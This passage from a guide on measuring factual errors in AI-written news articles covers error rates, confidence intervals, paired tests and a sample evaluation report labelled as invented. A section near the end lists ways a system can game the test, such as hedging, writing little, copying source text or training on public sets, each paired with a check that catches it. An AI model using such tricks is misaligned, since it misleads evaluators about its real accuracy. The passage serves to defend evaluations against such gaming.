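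Errors often cluster, though. A model that confuses Whitlock with Paul Renner will probably get several claims wrong in the same article. In the TikTok study by Hagar and colleagues, Gemini's faulty answers contained an average of four hallucinations, and ChatGPT's 1.5. The share of articles with an error is the average number of errors per article divided by the average number per faulty article. Here is how 40 errors in 100 articles of 40 claims could fall:

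| How the errors fall | Faulty articles | Clean-article rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one in an article | 40 | 60% |
| Independently | About 33 | About 67% |
| Four in every faulty article | 10 | 90% |

The claim rate is 99 per cent in every row. When errors cluster, an editor sees fewer faulty articles, but each one needs more work. The clean-article rate can't replace the claim rate either, because it doesn't count the errors in each faulty article. In that small study, Gemini and ChatGPT both made errors in 40 per cent of their answers, but Gemini's faulty answers contained more errors.

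One result can even be worse than another by one rate and better by the other. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that look up legal documents before answering. On questions about data protection law, one system had unsupported claims in 48.3 per cent of its answers, and 9.5 per cent of its claims were unsupported. On another set of legal questions, a different system had unsupported claims in 45.8 per cent of its answers, but 17.9 per cent of its claims were unsupported.

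OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* presents such results well. It reports the share of incorrect claims alongside the share of responses with a major error and the number of correct claims per response. GPT-5's main model got 9.6 per cent of its claims wrong, compared with 12.9 per cent for GPT-4o, but it also made fewer correct claims per response, 5.9 compared with 6.8. The reasoning version of GPT-5 got only 4.5 per cent wrong and made 7.2 correct claims per response, so its low error rate didn't come from saying less.

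### How many fact sets a test needs

Suppose Y writes one article from each of 60 fact sets and 48 are clean, a rate of 80 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary from one sample of fact sets to another, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) ≈ 0.052

A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the rate is uncertain by about 10 points in each direction.

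This formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's "95 per cent" intervals contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time. If all 20 articles in a test are clean, the formula gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 84 to 100 per cent for the 20 clean articles and 68 to 88 per cent for Y.

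It takes many more articles to separate two systems. Testers usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. To separate clean-article rates of 80 and 70 per cent, each system needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

independent articles.

Having both systems write from the same fact sets makes this much cheaper, because a difficult set tends to cause errors in both systems' articles. Suppose the 60 sets come out like this:

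| | X's article is clean | X's article has an error |
|---|---|---|
| Y's article is clean | 39 | 9 |
| Y's article has an error | 3 | 9 |

Only the 12 sets with different results help to separate the systems. Y did better on nine and X on three, and 12 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 15 per cent of the time, so we can't yet conclude that Y is better. If this pattern is typical, about 150 fact sets would be enough to show a difference, compared with 290 without pairing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the difference between two models on the same question usually varies about as much as one model's score does, which gives a similar reduction.

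### Several articles from one fact set

Five articles from each of 60 sets make 300, but they don't count as 300 independent articles. If the conflicting birth counts cause an error in one of a system's Ellery articles, they will probably cause one in the others. Suppose the correlation between articles from the same set is 0.6, where 1 would mean that they were always all clean or all faulty. The 300 articles are then worth only

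300 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 88

independent ones. The uncertainty around 80 per cent is about 8 points either way, not the 4.5 points that 300 independent articles would give. Even 100 articles per set would barely improve on that, so the tester would do better to write more fact sets.

Ignoring this is a common mistake. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical AI tests report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

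Repeats are more useful for comparing two systems, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between fact sets. On the same assumptions, having each system write five articles per set reduces the number of sets needed from about 150 to 56. In a similar example from Wang, a test of 164 programming problems, pairing reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

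Comparing more systems creates more chances for a false alarm. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined a ranking of nine models on 14,042 questions. Once he allowed for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models could have been chance. Pairing the results question by question might have confirmed more of the gaps, but he had only the overall scores. Four systems make six pairs. Holm's method, a standard correction, tests the strongest result at 5 per cent divided by six, the next at 5 per cent divided by five, and so on until one fails.

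### How systems can game the test

A company that knows the scoring rules can tune its system to them. Each of these tricks improves one score and leaves a trace in another:

| Trick | What it improves | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Copying entries from the file | Supported claims | Average length of copied runs, compared with the journalists' |
| Hedging everything | Clean-article rate | Doubts added to facts that the file states outright |
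| Writing very little | Clean-article rate | Share of essential facts used |
| Submitting the best of many attempts | Every score | The tester runs the system and keeps every article |
| Training on published fact sets | Every score | Separate results for public and private sets |

Some copying is unavoidable, since there are few ways to write "will close its maternity ward on 1 March". The journalists' articles show how much is normal. In the study of news summaries, the model copied runs averaging 12.1 words, compared with about two for the freelancers. A test of full articles should leave out quotations when measuring copying, because the brief requires writers to copy those exactly.

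Unnecessary hedging is harder to catch. Many claim checkers will accept "The hospital may close its maternity ward, possibly on 1 March", because anything certain is also possible. But the press release gives a definite date, so the sentence makes the fact sound less certain than it is. The setter can list the facts that need no hedge, and the checker can look for places where the article adds doubt to them.

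In a quiz, declining to answer can be the right choice. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares a small GPT-5 model, which declined 52 per cent of questions and got 26 per cent wrong, with the older o4-mini, which declined 1 per cent and got 75 per cent wrong. The two models answered almost the same share of questions correctly. But a score that ignores declined questions rewards caution. In Cheng and colleagues' search test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right on 89.7 per cent of the questions it attempted, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's 87.6. When all questions were counted, Gemini led by 83.8 to 69.8. The Ellery writer has far less reason to hedge than a model in a quiz, because the answers are in the file.

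Very short articles fail on completeness because they omit essential facts. Checking each article against a list of those facts leaves less room for argument than the method in FACTS Grounding, which uses AI judges to disqualify empty answers.

### Private sets, replacements and funding

FACTS Grounding keeps half its tasks private to prevent manipulation, but its final score combines the two halves, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead*. Reporting a separate score for each half would be more useful, because a system that does much better on the public half may have trained on it.

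A newsroom can keep its 60 scored sets private and publish an extra one, such as Ellery, as a sample. After each round it could retire 15 sets, publish them so that outsiders can inspect the test, and write 15 new ones. If an old system is still available, running it on the new sets shows whether they are easier than the old ones. The newsroom should also repeat the test when a company updates its model. How to adjust evaluations to such updates is an open question, according to Mitchell's note in Dungee's briefing.

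The report should include who built the test and who paid for it. Li and colleagues note that AI companies now use tests to advertise their models. Google built the original FACTS Grounding ranking, and Google's models led it. Readers need to know about that connection, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong.

### A model report

A report on the hospital example's test might look like this. All the details are invented.

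**Local News Writing Test, round 1, December 2026**

| | |
|---|---|
| Task | News stories of up to 250 words for a weekly local paper |
| Material | 60 private, invented fact sets; the Ellery County set and its brief are public as an unscored sample |
| Systems | X (version 3.1) and Y (version 8.0), 1 to 4 December, default settings, no web search, five articles per set |
| Journalists | 12 local reporters, ten articles each, one hour per article, no web or AI |
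| Claim checking | Software read about 27,000 claims; editors reviewed every flag and 1,000 unflagged claims, and found one missed error |
| Effect of missed errors | Clean-article rates may be about 4 points too high |
| Leakage check | Neither system beat chance on questions about the facts without the file |

| Result | System X | System Y | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 300 | 300 | 120 |
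| Clean-article rate (95% interval) | 70% (60 to 79) | 80% (70 to 87) | 85% (75 to 91) |
| Articles with a serious distortion or invention | 15% | 3% | 4% |
| Clean articles with every essential fact | 58% | 52% | 72% |
| Supported claims, including permitted inferences | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Claims per article | 40 | 34 | 38 |
| Distortions and inventions per faulty article | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Outside claims per article | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
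| Completeness | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Writing, out of 100 | 85 | 74 | 87 |
| Average copied run, in words | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Average writing time | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 52 minutes |

| | |
|---|---|
| Y compared with X | Y's clean-article rate is 10 points higher (95% interval 3 to 17) |
| Journalists compared with Y | The journalists' rate is 5 points higher (95% interval −3 to 13), so the test does not separate them |
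| Next round | 15 sets retired and published, 15 new ones added |
| Builders and funding | Three former local editors built the test, and a journalism charity paid for it. The maker of Y gave free access to its system but did not see the fact sets before the run. |
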